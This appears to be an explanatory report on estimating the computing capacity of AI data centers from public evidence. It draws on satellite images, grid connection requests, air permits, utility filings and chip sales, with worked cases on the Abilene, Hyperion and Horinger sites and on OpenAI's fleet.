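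In late 2024, about a year before Epoch AI launched the database, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images have limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, it is difficult to tell from an image how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power it uses.

Satellite images don't show the type of chip, because the roof hides the hardware. Epoch AI normally infers the type from who owns the site and when it opened, and the estimated number of chips depends on that guess too. Epoch AI's results suggest that an image can give a site's power capacity to within a factor of 1.4 most of the time, provided that the cooling equipment is visible and the analyst identifies it correctly. Power consumption is harder to estimate from an image, because an operator can leave part of a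 fully equipped building idle.

In its reply, the Federation of American Scientists accepts that ordinary satellite images can't show chips, but defends their more limited use for checking visible construction independently and making broad estimates of capacity. Its main example is a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Khazna, the largest data center builder in the Middle East and North Africa, announced the project in October 2024 as 20 halls of 5 MW each.

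Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this, showing the outline of the site and a dark line across it. A sharper image from a month later shows that the line was a road under construction.

Satellite images do not support Khazna's next claim, made on 21 April 2025, that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and large areas of bare ground on the eastern side, and the steel frame still looked incomplete on 22 August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but if it meant the frame, the announcement was at least four months early.

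Khazna's schedule also changed. It first said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it gave December 2026 for the first phase. Large data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, which would put this one between April 2026 and April 2027, counting from the project's announcement. An analyst with the images and the usual construction times would have had good reason to doubt the first date from the beginning.

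The Ajman case is good evidence that images can correct a company's construction claims. It doesn't answer Heim and Pilz's points about chips or power, because the images don't test the 100 MW total, which is Khazna's own figure. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that images taken before the roof goes on may show the hall's floor layout, from which an analyst might estimate the number of racks. It doesn't try this at Ajman.

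Thermal images may help estimate how much power a site is using. SatVu (2025), which sells them, released one of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, that shows heat from the cooling systems and substations. Each pixel covers 3.5 metres, which is too coarse for counting small fans but fine enough to show which large pieces of equipment are warm. A warm cooling unit shows that something in the building is using power. SatVu launched another thermal satellite in March 2026.

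## Power connection filings, air permits and other local records

Anyone building a large AI site must deal with a utility, an environmental agency and usually a county or city government, and many of the resulting records are public. Some appear years before any construction is visible. Most contain a figure in megawatts, but its meaning depends on who filed the document and why.

### Five kinds of megawatts

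- Requested power is what a developer asks a utility or grid operator to connect. Asking usually commits it to very little.
- Contracted power is what a utility has agreed to supply, often rising over several years to a maximum.
- Permitted power is the capacity of the generators that a regulator allows on the site.
- Connected power is what the finished substations and lines can deliver.
- Drawn power is what the site actually uses.

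To estimate the number of chips, an analyst needs the site's peak facility power. Connected power usually comes closest, provided the analyst knows which buildings the connection serves. Drawn power is the only power figure that proves the machines are running, but utilities generally keep a single customer's consumption confidential.

### Requests to connect to the grid

A developer files an interconnection request with the local utility or grid operator, which studies whether the grid can handle the new load. The figure in the request is the most power the developer might eventually want.

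Texas shows how far these figures can be from reality. ERCOT (2026), the operator of most of the state's grid, counted 445.8 GW of requests from large electricity users in April 2026, at the following stages:

| Stage | GW |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted yet | 321 |
| Under review | 93.7 |
| Further planning requirements met | 22 |
| Approved but not operating | 3.2 |
| Operating | 5.9 |

Only 1.3% of the requested power belonged to projects that were already running. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) bases that share on the sum of each project's highest recorded consumption, which overstates demand at any one moment because the peaks came at different times.

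The total had reached about 474 GW by June, with data centers making up about 90% of it, according to ERCOT's *Assessing the Grid* (2026). The data center share, about 427 GW in Texas alone, is more than 20 times the facility power of all 96 sites in Epoch AI's worldwide database. The Texas grid's record demand from all customers is 85.5 GW, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*.

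Power connection requests overstate future construction. A developer may apply before it has a tenant or financing, because a place in the queue is valuable in itself. It may also apply in several places for a single project. And applicants tend to request enough power for a full campus, including phases they may never build. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* describes working out how much of the load will arrive as a major undertaking for utilities. ERCOT's queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025.

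Texas has changed its procedure partly because of this surge in requests. Its old system could handle a queue of 40 to 50 projects. Under rules that state regulators approved on 18 June 2026, ERCOT will study large requests together in batches (*New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users*, ERCOT, 2026).

Queue totals don't include company or site names, so they are not much use for identifying a particular cluster. New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* calls the project details hazy. Lists of individual projects are more helpful. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported new load announcements in 2024, many for large data centers, and Epoch AI uses these as evidence.

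### Utility applications to state regulators

In many states a utility needs a regulator's permission to build power plants and charge its customers for them. The utility has to explain why it needs the plants, and if the reason is one enormous data center, the application can reveal a lot about that data center.

Entergy Louisiana applied on 30 October 2024 to build three gas plants, two of them beside a customer's site in the north of the state. According to S&P Global (2024), the application came before Meta announced its data center there, now called Hyperion, and the utility expected the plants to start up in 2028 and 2029. The application, as quoted by Power Magazine, gives each plant a capacity of 754 MW, for a total of 2,262 MW.

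The application doesn't publicly disclose how much power the data center will use. Kunkel (2025), *Direct Testimony and Exhibits of Catherine Kunkel*, is testimony given in the case for a consumer group and the Union of Concerned Scientists. The public copy identifies the customer as Laidley LLC, a Meta subsidiary, but the data center's load is blacked out.

The plants' capacity is therefore only a rough substitute for the missing number. If all 2,262 MW went to the site at a peak PUE of 1.2, the site would have about 1,900 MW of IT power. If only the two adjacent plants supplied it, at a peak PUE of 1.4, it would have about 1,100 MW. The actual figure could also fall outside this range, because a utility keeps some capacity in reserve and a data center on the grid can draw on the utility's other plants. An analyst in late 2024 could reasonably have concluded that someone was planning one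 of the world's largest data centers in northern Louisiana, to reach full power around the end of the decade, but could not have determined how many chips it would hold.

The Louisiana Public Service Commission approved the plants on 20 August 2025, according to Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms*. Entergy filed a second application on 25 March 2026, and the legal notice in the Madison Journal's *Filing Notice* describes the customer only as a new one planning a facility in northeast Louisiana. Meta announced a second data center next to Hyperion soon afterwards, and Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Meta Demands More Energy & Entergy Plans for More Gas-Fired Power* (2026) connects the application to it. Entergy says the expansion includes seven more gas plants with over 5,200 MW and about 240 miles of high-voltage lines, which Meta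 will pay for. With the original three plants, that makes over 7,400 MW, so an estimate of Meta's plans based on the 2024 application would have been too low by a factor of three within 18 months.

Utilities also file their contracts with large customers, and these are better evidence than requests because the customer takes on obligations. But the contracted figure is a schedule for future deliveries. Northern Indiana Public Service Company (NIPSCO) agreed to supply Amazon from January 2027, with deliveries rising to 2.4 GW by the end of 2032. Particle News' *NIPSCO details $7 billion buildout to power Amazon data centers in Indiana* adds that Amazon can choose once, by March 2029, to cut 1,200 MW. So 2.4 GW is the most that Amazon might use at the end of 2032, and the final figure could be half of that. The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2026) calls the customer "Data Center Customer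 #1" in the title of its order on the contract.

A different utility, Indiana Michigan Power, serves Amazon's New Carlisle campus. Its terms for new customers of at least 70 MW at one site include a minimum contract of 12 years, up from two. According to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indiana ratepayer advocates hail ‘landmark’ settlement with data centers, utility company*, customers can add up to five years to increase their load. A company that signs on these terms is probably serious, but it may not use its full contracted load until five years after service begins.

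### Air permits for generators

Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center's owner needs a permit for them. The application usually gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. It may also include the site's address, the number of buildings and even blueprints.

Owners often size their backup generators to cover the site's peak demand. When they do, the generators' total capacity is a good estimate of facility power. But Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes far below peak demand, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI sites. One likely reason is that a training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut, so an owner may back up only the cooling pumps, storage and network, and not the chips. The total can also be too high if it includes spare generators or generators for later buildings.

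Some owners also build their own gas turbines or gas engines, often because the grid can't supply them soon enough. These need air permits too, which owners in Texas can get very quickly. Route Fifty's *In the West Texas oil patch, companies plan gas power plants* (2026) reports that many gas projects for data centers with up to 500 MW have received permits within a month. One company applied just before Christmas for 206 gas generators totalling 519 MW at a data center outside San Antonio, and had its permit in January. A permit granted this quickly is weak evidence that the owner has the money or the customers to go ahead.

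Owners may also install less equipment than a permit allows, or occasionally more. In 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis showed more turbines than the permits covered.

### Working through the Abilene air permit

The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's draft *Federal Operating Permit* for the Abilene campus lists every generator. Like Google's permit in Omaha, it would be hard to find by searching for the AI company, because the site is listed as Longhorn Data Center and the holder is the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association. But it gives the latitude and longitude, which anyone can check against a satellite image.

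The permit lists 62 emergency diesel generators:

| Number | Capacity of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 3 MW | 66 MW |
| 28 | 2.8 MW | 78.4 MW |
| 3 | 2.5 MW | 7.5 MW |
| 9 | 2 MW | 18 MW |
| 62 | | 169.9 MW |

It also lists ten gas turbines. In the application file, Meszaros (2025, *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center*) and other consultants describe five as 38 MW machines and five as 34.1 MW machines, for a total of 360.5 MW. The developer expected to run each turbine all 8,760 hours of the year and to use the diesels only in emergencies.

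Epoch AI treats the air permit application as covering Buildings 1 and 2. At its estimate of 147 MW per building, these two need about 294 MW of facility power at their peak. Here is what an analyst would have concluded from each total alone:

- If the diesels covered the peak, the two buildings would need 169.9 MW, or about 121 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4. That is enough for about 58,000 Blackwell GPUs, when the two buildings hold roughly 100,000.
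- If the turbines covered the peak, the buildings would need 360.5 MW, which is 23% too high. On-site plants usually have some spare capacity, so that a turbine can stop for repairs. Without its two largest turbines the Abilene plant would produce 284.5 MW, much closer to the estimated need.

Adding the sources together would give an even worse estimate. The campus also had a 200 MW substation at this stage, which brings the total with the turbines and diesels to 730 MW, two and a half times what the buildings could use. The sources overlap because a backup replaces a source that has failed. Data Center Dynamics' *Natural gas plant planned for Stargate AI data center campus* reports that the developer's application described the turbines as "primary and backup power", which may explain why there are so few diesels.

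The application file also shows how these figures change. The description in the first application, from January 2025, assumes the "full buildout" of the facility. In March the developer, Crusoe, told the state's reviewer that it needed to add emergency generators, so an analyst who relied on the January version could have undercounted them. The owner's name changed in June.

By 2026, according to The Texas Tribune, Crusoe had built the ten turbines and 62 diesels and was seeking permission for 41 more turbines and 18 more diesels. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* lists the planned turbines at 1,398 MW, which matches 41 machines of 34.1 MW each.

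Not every document gives a figure in megawatts. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* for this expansion lists only tons of pollution. It's still possible to get a rough figure from it, because the agency published a second *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* for the five existing 34.1 MW turbines, which total 170.5 MW. Those five would emit up to 77.95 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and the expansion up to 760.33 tons:

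760.33 ÷ 77.95 × 170.5 MW ≈ 1,660 MW

The same calculation with volatile organic compounds gives about 1,200 MW. The actual figure, 1,398 MW, is between the two estimates. The method assumes that both sets of equipment pollute equally per megawatt. This is only roughly true, because the five turbines may burn diesel for up to 200 hours a year and the expansion may include other machines. The method would still be accurate enough to distinguish a 1 GW project from a 100 MW one.

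### Building, water and tax records

Building records are mostly useful for dates. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Project Plaid* (2025) lists "Crusoe Building 3" at Abilene as a single-storey data center of 484,960 square feet costing $292 million, with construction scheduled from 21 March 2025 to 21 March 2026. The schedule was accurate, since the building looked complete in satellite images from 24 March 2026, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that it began operating two months later. The listed cost covers only construction, so it doesn't indicate how much computing the building holds. Epoch AI puts the total cost of each building, including chips, at about $3.9 billion.

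Water records can help estimate power use at sites that cool by evaporation. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 9 megajoules of heat, so a site that evaporated a million gallons a day would remove about 105 MW of heat on average. However, permits usually give a maximum volume, and some of the water is drained rather than evaporated. The method doesn't work for air-cooled sites like Abilene, which use very little water.

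Companies that ask a county for a tax reduction often have to describe what they plan to build. Crusoe's filings in Armstrong County, Texas, for a project called Goodnight described a two-phase development. The company later amended them to add gas turbines and batteries. New Project Media's *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix* reports that the amended filings also left out some details of the original plans. By then Crusoe had agreed to sell the project to Google, so the original filings are out of date on ownership even though they describe the site in more detail.

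### Combining the evidence at Abilene

Epoch AI reached its figure of 147 MW per building by comparing six estimates between 139 and 190 MW. Anyone can reconstruct rough versions of several such estimates from public figures, though Epoch AI may have calculated its own differently:

| Evidence | Public figure | Facility power per building |
|---|---|---|
| Crusoe's total for the campus | 1.2 GW for eight buildings | 150 MW |
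| Substations | 200 MW and 1 GW for eight buildings | 150 MW |
| Oracle's statement to investors | 618 MW of IT power for six buildings | 144 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4 |
| Chips | 50,000 GPUs per building | 146 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4 |
| Gas turbines | 360.5 MW for two buildings | 180 MW |
| Diesel generators | 169.9 MW for two buildings | 85 MW |

The top four rows are within about 4% of each other, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. The campus total, the number of chips and an earlier figure of 103 MW of IT power per building all come from Crusoe, and 103 MW is exactly one sixth of Oracle's 618 MW. The owner of the buildings and the owner of the chips probably work from the same design documents. If the design changed, or if both companies rounded up, all these figures would be wrong together.

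The cooling model is less precise, but it is valuable because it starts from equipment that Epoch AI counted in images. A large shortfall in cooling would have been a reason to doubt the companies' figures. The substations are partly independent evidence too, since images show that they exist, but their capacity comes from a construction contractor's description of the project. The generators are the least useful for the final number, but they confirm that the campus needs hundreds of megawatts and show that it doesn't depend entirely on the grid.

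At Abilene, "200 MW" can refer to the first substation, which is connected power for the whole facility, or to the IT power of the first two buildings, which Epoch AI puts at 206 MW. Epoch AI says the substation could power both buildings, but it also estimates that they need about 294 MW at their peak, so the turbines would have to supply the rest.

The sources also complement each other on dates. A state filing gave 24 December 2025 as the completion date for the data halls in Building 2, and images taken before and after are consistent with that date. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above on 24 March 2026. But Oracle said on 22 April that 200 MW was operating, which is only enough for Buildings 1 and 2, so Epoch AI moved its estimate for Buildings 3 and 4 to late May. On 10 September Oracle said it had delivered six buildings.

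There was no such statement for Buildings 7 and 8. Epoch AI estimated that they would be operating by 1 November because Building 8 looked about as far along in March as Building 3 had seven months before it opened. A quarter of Epoch AI's current figure for Abilene, 824 MW of IT power, therefore depends on the assumption that Oracle and Crusoe kept up their earlier pace.

### When to trust a filing and when to trust an image

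Filings show what a company intends to do much better than satellite images can. The application for the ten Abilene turbines dates from January 2025, and images show only five in place eight months later. In Louisiana, the public had a figure for Hyperion's power plants in 2024, over three years before the first plant was due to start and when no image could have shown it.

Satellite images show what exists better than filings do, because plans change. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, but according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, it decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft has since partnered with Crusoe on a 900 MW site next door. An outsider can't tell from a permit application for more turbines which of these companies will use the power. In Wisconsin, satellite images showed that Microsoft had paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in January 2025, which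 suggested it would open later than planned.

When a filing and a recent image conflict, the image is usually better evidence of what is on the site today. The filing is a reasonable starting point for estimating what will be there next year, especially if the owner has already begun the work.

How much an analyst can find depends heavily on location. Texas puts detailed air permits and building registrations online, but ERCOT publishes only totals for its queue. Louisiana's regulator holds public hearings on a utility's plans to serve a single customer, but the customer's load can remain secret. Even within one state, only some local governments put their permits online.

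The gap is wider abroad, where Epoch AI finds the rules vary even more. In its Memphis case study, the Federation of American Scientists could check images against turbine permits and the city utility's statements about how much power xAI had requested and was receiving. In its case study of Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, it had only the developer's press releases to compare with the images.

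## From megawatts to chips

Dividing a site's estimated IT power by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips, but it is hard to know which chip to assume.

### Counting the power around a chip

Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts, but a working chip also needs its share of the equipment around it. Epoch AI adds this in two steps:

1. Server overhead covers the rest of the server, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. Nvidia's specifications for its eight-GPU H100 server imply a factor of 1.82, which brings each H100 to about 1,275 watts.
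2. IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers, such as storage and the switches that link racks. Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.14 for every chip, based on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for GB200 racks.

The conversion is then:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

For 100 MW of H100s:

1,275 watts × 1.14 ≈ 1,453 watts per chip

100,000,000 ÷ 1,453 ≈ 69,000 chips

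Server overhead varies by server type. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 1,833 watts of server power for each GPU in a GB200 rack. The GPU itself takes 1,200 watts, so the factor is only 1.53. The other server equipment draws a similar amount per GPU for the H100 (575 watts) and the GB200 (633 watts), but the GB200 chip uses more power, so the overhead is proportionally smaller. Multiplying 1.53 by the 1.14 for IT overhead gives the combined factor of 1.74 used earlier for Abilene. An analyst who applied 1.74 to H100s would estimate about 82,000 chips from 100 MW, which is 19% too many.

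This table converts 100 MW of IT power for five types of chip:

| Chip | IT power per chip | Number of chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 69,000 | 1 | 69,000 |
| Nvidia Blackwell GPU in a GB200 rack | 2,090 W | 48,000 | 2.53 | 121,000 |
| Nvidia Blackwell GPU in a GB300 rack | 2,216 W | 45,000 | 2.53 | 114,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 115,000 | 0.66 | 75,000 |
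| Google TPUv7 | about 1,740 W | 57,000 | 2.3 | 132,000 |

The Nvidia rows are the most reliable, because Nvidia publishes the power of whole servers. Amazon hasn't published official power specifications for Trainium2, so the 871 watts is an estimate by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Trainium2's efficiency would put the total between about 64,000 and 90,000 H100e.

The TPU row is the least reliable. Google has said that 9,216 of these chips need nearly 10 MW, and XPU.pub, a publication about AI processors, infers from this that each chip needs about 1 kilowatt. The table multiplies that figure by 1.74. If Google's 10 MW already includes the servers, only the factor of 1.14 applies, and 100 MW would hold about 88,000 TPUs, or 202,000 H100e. An analyst who knows that a site uses TPUs but not which generation could use Epoch AI's average for Google's TPU fleet, which gives about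 101,000 H100e per 100 MW.

The choice of chip usually matters more than the exact overhead. Epoch AI's range for IT overhead is 1.00 to 1.35, which would put 100 MW of GB200s between 102,000 and 138,000 H100e. But an analyst who thought the same site held H100s would get 69,000 H100e, which is too low by a factor of about 1.8. They would also count 69,000 chips instead of 48,000, overstating the number of chips while understating their capacity. If the power estimate were also too low by a factor of 1.4, the capacity estimate would be too low by a factor of about 2.5.

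Conversion rates go out of date because chips keep getting more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power of a single site has been doubling every 10 months, and the record computing capacity every 7 months. At those rates, capacity per megawatt at the record sites grows by a factor of about 1.4 each year.

### Inferring the chip from the owner's purchases

When nobody has named the chip, Epoch AI identifies the company that owns the hardware, checks its own estimates of what that company was acquiring, and assumes that chips start running about one quarter after they are sold. This method gives a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7 for a Google site that opened in the first quarter of 2026, and Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU, for a Microsoft site operating by the second quarter of 2025. The company that owns the chips may not own the building. At Abilene, for example, Crusoe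 constructed the buildings, but the relevant chip purchases are Oracle's.

The lag matters most when one generation of chips is replacing another. According to Epoch AI, Blackwell made up about a third of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter ending in January 2025 and nearly 70% of its compute revenue in the next. Suppose a 100 MW site opened in summer 2025, with its power split between H100s and GB200s in the same proportions as Nvidia's revenue. This is a reasonable shortcut because the price ratio between a Blackwell GPU and an H100 is about the same as their power ratio. The site would have about 86,000 H100e with the earlier quarter's mix and 105,000 with the later one.

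An average like this makes sense for a company's whole fleet, but a single hall may hold only one kind of chip. In that case, the right answer is 69,000 or 121,000, and both averages are wrong.

There is little evidence on the lag between receiving hardware and using it. Epoch AI cites the cloud company CoreWeave, which reported taking about three months to start earning money from hardware it received, and had cut this to weeks by late 2025. Epoch AI uses a lag of 1.5 to 6 months when it estimates OpenAI's fleet.

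### Where the inference fails

The owner of a site often doesn't reveal which chips it holds, because the largest buyers use several kinds. Amazon has both Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs, Google has both TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and about a fifth of Meta's AI computing capacity comes from AMD. If an analyst assumes Trainium2 for an Amazon site that holds GB200s, the estimate will be too low by a factor of 1.6.

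Some sites hold more than one generation of chips. xAI's Colossus 1 opened in September 2024 with 100,000 GPUs from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. By the end of 2025 it had 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, or about 276,000 H100e. These chips would need about 353 MW by the table's figures. An analyst who knew only the power would estimate 243,000 H100e (12% too low) if they assumed the site still held only Hoppers, or 428,000 (55% too high) if they assumed it held only the newer GB200s.

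Companies can also replace chips after a site opens. If the new chips use about as much power as the old ones, the cooling equipment outside might look much the same, so the analyst would have no reason to revise the estimate.

Installation problems can keep chips out of use for longer than the usual lag. In early 2025, many GB200 racks had heating problems, which reportedly delayed their use by months after cloud companies received them. An analyst who assumed a one-quarter lag could have credited a site with Blackwell GPUs that weren't yet running.

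Epoch AI bases its estimate of xAI's chip holdings on its analysis of xAI's data centers, so using that estimate to infer which chips are in those data centers would be circular. Its estimates for Amazon have some of the same problem. Epoch AI says it uses only the independent parts of the ownership data when inferring which chips a data center contains.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a data center campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the campus's capacity with the same cooling model and the same kind of reasoning about chips that Epoch AI uses for American sites.

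Public records on Chinese data centers are harder to use. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, explain that the largest tenant doesn't file the annual report required of US-listed companies, that several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and that most primary sources are in Chinese. Published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15.

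The Horinger campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, so cooling equipment is a better guide than shape to which ones hold AI servers. In August 2026 one building in the North zone had three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and another had no visible cooling. Roofs in the South zone had many more towers and chillers, so Cottier and Bye left out the North zone. They also found Huawei documents indicating that the campus uses servers designed mainly for training and running large models.

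The cooling model gave a total of 286 MW of IT power for the remaining four buildings. Three of them showed the coloured fringes left by spinning fans, and one image appeared to show water vapour above a cooling tower. The fourth looked structurally complete in June but showed no sign of running. According to a local government announcement, it passed a completion filing around 23 September. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* allows three more months to install the servers and estimates that the building will open on 22 December 2026.

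The same page lists only 170 MW for the three operating buildings, and 216 MW for all four. The totals are lower than 286 MW because Epoch AI assumes that some of the racks are empty. It multiplies each building's capacity by the reported rack occupancy of the surrounding Horinger New Area, about 76%:

286 MW × 0.76 ≈ 217 MW

The occupancy figure covers the whole area, which may include ordinary data centers, so it might not apply to Huawei's AI buildings. If their racks were full, the site would have about a third more capacity.

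The chips are easier to identify here because the owner, Huawei, makes its own AI chips, called Ascend. Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's chip sales and a four-month lag to infer which Ascend models are installed. They concluded that the first building has a mix of the 910B and the newer 910C, and that the others have only the 910C. They estimate that about 105,000 910C and 8,000 910B chips are operating.

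They count each 910C as 0.76 H100e, which puts the site at about 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

The sales figures behind this are less reliable than Nvidia's. Epoch AI takes Huawei's volumes from outside analysts, and it isn't clear whether they are counting chips sold or chips already installed. If they count installed chips, adding the four-month lag counts the same delay twice. This would matter little at Horinger, because only the first building is thought to have a mix of chips. The total is also plausible, since analysts estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and Horinger would account for about 11% of them.

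Epoch AI's figures for the three buildings with only 910C chips, including one that has yet to open, imply about 1,560 watts of IT power per chip. At that rate, 100 MW would power about 64,000 chips, or 49,000 H100e, which is 40% of what the same power provides with GB200s. As a rough check, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* describes a Huawei system of 384 910C chips that uses about four times the power of a GB200 rack. A GB200 rack has 72 GPUs at 1,833 watts each, so it draws about 132 kilowatts. The Huawei system would therefore draw about 528 kilowatts, which is 1,375 watts per chip, or about 1,570 watts with the IT overhead.

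### How Horinger compares with the largest American site

Cottier and Bye compare Horinger with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world by computing capacity. Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. The confidence interval is wide, but even at its upper end of 141,000 H100e, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

Most of the gap comes from the amount of power, and the rest from the chips. Fourteen times Horinger's capacity is about 1.1 million H100e. If Colossus 2 uses Blackwell GPUs in GB200 or GB300 racks, that capacity would need between 900 MW and 1 GW of IT power, five to six times Horinger's 170 MW. The remaining factor of about 2.5 is the difference in capacity per megawatt, so comparing the two sites by power alone would greatly understate the gap.

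Horinger has about as much capacity as the leading site had two years earlier. Epoch AI lists a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, as the largest in August 2024, with 80,000 H100e. According to Epoch AI, xAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s. Horinger has about four times that capacity, although Cottier and Bye expect that the campus serves many users.

Newer chips are not always faster. Epoch AI expects the next building at Horinger to open in February 2028 with Ascend 950 chips. The building can reportedly hold 100,000 of them, which Epoch AI reduces to about 76,000 using the same occupancy rate. It would add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, or about half an H100 per chip, which makes the Ascend 950 slower than the 910C on this measure.

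The chip type is less certain at VNET's data center campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the campus has 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100e, using Ascend 910C chips "possibly" owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. The method starts from the owner's purchases, so uncertainty about the owner makes the chip type uncertain too.

The Ulanqab figures also imply about 14% more capacity per megawatt than those for the 910C buildings at Horinger, even though Epoch AI assumes the same chip at both sites. The gap matches the IT overhead, so one of the two calculations may have left that overhead out, but a different server design could also explain the gap.

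## Chip purchases, cloud contracts and the size of a company's fleet

An analyst can also start from how many chips the makers sold, who bought them, and what developers paid to rent them. This evidence covers sites that nobody has found on a satellite image. It supports an estimate of a company's whole fleet rather than a single cluster, since a cloud bill rarely gives the location of the chips.

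### Counting the chips sold

Chipmakers report their revenue every quarter. An analyst who knows roughly how that revenue divides among chip models, and what each model sells for, can estimate how many of each were sold. For example, $30 billion from a chip that sells for $30,000 would mean a million chips.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide sales at roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million. Not all of these chips were running, because a chipmaker counts revenue when it delivers the hardware, sometimes to a server manufacturer that still has to assemble it. About 16 million H100e were in use at the end of 2025 if chips start running one quarter after sale, or about 12 million if they start after two. The difference is larger than the combined fleets of OpenAI and Anthropic.

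Worldwide chip sales set only a loose upper limit on how many chips any one developer can have. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used around 20 to 30% of cumulative sales. Finding one developer's share requires evidence about who bought the chips and who uses them.

For Google DeepMind, the buyer is its parent company. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, that 69% of this was running, and that DeepMind used 46% of the running chips:

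4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million H100e

The first number comes from sales evidence. The last, DeepMind's share of Google's chips, is largely a guess, because Google also rents chips to customers and uses them for advertising and search. That share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds. Meta's fleet is similarly hard to divide, because its systems for recommending posts and advertisements use perhaps half of its AI chips.

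### Unnamed customers in financial reports

A company that depends on a few large buyers often has to disclose this to investors in a customer-concentration note. The note typically lists each large buyer's percentage of revenue under a label such as "Customer A". Companies often use 10% of revenue as the threshold for including a buyer.

The cloud company CoreWeave had about $2 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026. One customer accounted for 45% of it, another for 20%, and nobody else for more than 10%. Epoch AI says the first is "almost certainly" Microsoft and the second "almost certainly" OpenAI. OpenAI would then have been paying about $400 million a quarter, or $1.6 billion a year. SemiAnalysis' surveys found that $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour (one H100e rented for one hour) was typical of long contracts in August 2025. At those prices, $1.6 billion a year pays for between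 114,000 and 141,000 H100e. Some of Microsoft's CoreWeave capacity may serve OpenAI too, so this could be an undercount.

The same note also shows that little of Meta's new contract was active. Meta had agreed to pay CoreWeave $14.2 billion through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. Because no third customer exceeded 10%, Meta was paying at most $800 million a year in early 2026. Dividing the contract's value evenly across its life would have given Meta about three times the most capacity it could have had.

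Nvidia's annual report for the year ending in January 2026 mentions "one AI research and deployment company" that accounted for a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. This is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. But Nvidia doesn't give a percentage, and the note doesn't help estimate how many chips OpenAI uses.

### OpenAI's fleet

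OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its total capacity over time. In 2025 it disclosed 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and an expected 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI rents nearly all of this, and in 2025 it used mostly Nvidia GPUs. Epoch AI converts the power to chips as follows:

1. Take the capacity added each year, which was 0.4 GW in 2024 and 1.3 GW in 2025.
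2. Assume that OpenAI's new chips had the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales about one quarter earlier.
3. Divide the added power among those models according to how much power each one's sales represent.
4. Convert each model's share of the power to chips, then to H100e, and add up the years. Earlier chips stay in the total because OpenAI mostly rents on contracts lasting several years.

The third step is easy to get wrong. Suppose Nvidia sold a million H100s needing 1,500 watts each and a million A100s, an older model, needing 1,000 watts each. The sales are equal in number, but H100s account for 60% of the power. If OpenAI added 100 MW that year, H100s would use 60 MW and A100s 40 MW, which is 40,000 chips of each.

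The estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. This is reasonable because it falls between the totals for fleets of a single chip type. If all 1.9 GW had gone to H100s, OpenAI would have had about 1.3 million H100e, and if all of it had gone to GB200s, about 2.3 million.

Part of the uncertainty is what OpenAI meant by "capacity". Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that it meant IT power. If it meant facility power, the fleet would be just over 1 million H100e, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low. Rounding also adds uncertainty, mainly to the early figures. A reported 0.2 GW could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, an error of up to 25%, but the same rounding changes 1.9 GW by less than 3%.

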